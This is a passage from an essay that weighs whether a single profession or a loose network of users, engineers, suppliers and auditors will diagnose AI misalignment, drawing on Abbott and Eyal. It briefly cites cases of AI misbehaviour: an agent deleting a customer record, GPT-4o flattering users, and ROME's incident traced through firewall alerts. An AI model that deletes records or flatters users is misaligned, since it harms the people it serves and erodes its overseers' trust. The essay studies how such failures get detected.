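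A voluntary code may not change much by itself. Mittelstadt cites an analysis of earlier research that found a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations built it into their culture and enforced it. Clients may also ignore the advice they pay for. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not put into practice.

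Customers could give the profession more power than the code does. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the technology trade association techUK, reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence and insurers are considering it when deciding on coverage. If insurers began to insist on a registered assessor, registration would become hard to avoid even without a legal requirement.

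BCS says no single regulation determines who inside an organization is responsible for AI assurance. Under the plan, an outside assessor could visit the distributor once a year and recommend that someone take charge of the agent, but the distributor would still have to decide who.

### Expertise without a profession

The sociologist Gil Eyal would object to looking for an owner at all. In a 2013 article, he argued that sociologists should study expertise as well as experts. He asks what has to be in place for anyone to do a task, rather than which group controls it, as Abbott does. He answers that expertise is a network of people, tools, concepts and institutions, and no single profession has to control it.

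Eyal's example is the rise in autism diagnoses. Autism was a rare diagnosis while many children with intellectual disabilities lived in institutions. As that system broke down, more parents raised their children at home and formed alliances with psychologists and therapists. The Society Pages' *Learning to See the Spectrum* explains that, in Eyal's account, the experts gained a new relationship with parents rather than new knowledge or skills. Parents began to take part in diagnosis and treatment, and doctors took their observations more seriously. Autism diagnoses increased, while diagnoses of childhood schizophrenia, which relied on clinical treatment without the parents, declined.

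A similar network for misalignment might begin when the distributor's sales clerk notices that a customer record is missing. The security team supplies the logs, an engineer reproduces the failure, and the supplier checks its training records. A public database shows that two other companies had the same problem. Together they can explain the deletion, although none could do so alone and none is in charge of the others.

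Several of the best-documented cases were already pieced together from more than one source. ROME's developers needed firewall alerts as well as their own training records. Users recognized GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI's engineers explained it. After the attack on Hugging Face, the two companies and outside investigators each supplied part of the explanation.

The history of autism is also a reason to be cautious about trends in reported misalignment. Eyal attributes at least part of the increase in autism diagnoses to a change in how people classified children. Similarly, if users and engineers become more familiar with misalignment, they may report more of it and less "user error", even if agents behave exactly as before.

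The comparison may not hold. Parents saw their children every day and had a strong reason to keep asking questions for years, whereas the distributor's customers may not know that it uses an agent. A network can also diagnose a problem without having the power to act on it, so even if Eyal is right about diagnosis, companies still need to give somebody the authority to switch off the agent on Friday night.

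No profession owns misalignment today, but both theories are consistent with this. Abbott would expect an unsettled period before one group took control, and during that period the work would look much like one of Eyal's networks. Later observations could distinguish the two theories.

| Question | Answer that would favor Abbott | Answer that would favor Eyal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose approval do insurers and regulators accept? | Only that of a particular profession | That of anyone with good evidence |
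| When does a user's report count? | After a recognized specialist confirms it | From the start, as part of the diagnosis |
| What do employers ask for? | The same qualification at most companies | AI duties spread across many jobs |
| Which companies find failures sooner? | Those that put one profession in charge | Those that share records widely, whoever is in charge |

The privacy job postings currently give some support to Eyal's view, and the UK's plan is meant to produce the result Abbott would expect. Comparing how quickly companies find failures would be the most informative, but companies would have to disclose failures they had missed for months.

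The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide an earlier test. If accountants, security assessors or evaluation groups take over the work and direct the other two, that would support Abbott's account. If audits still combine all three several years later, with none in control, Eyal's account would look more convincing.
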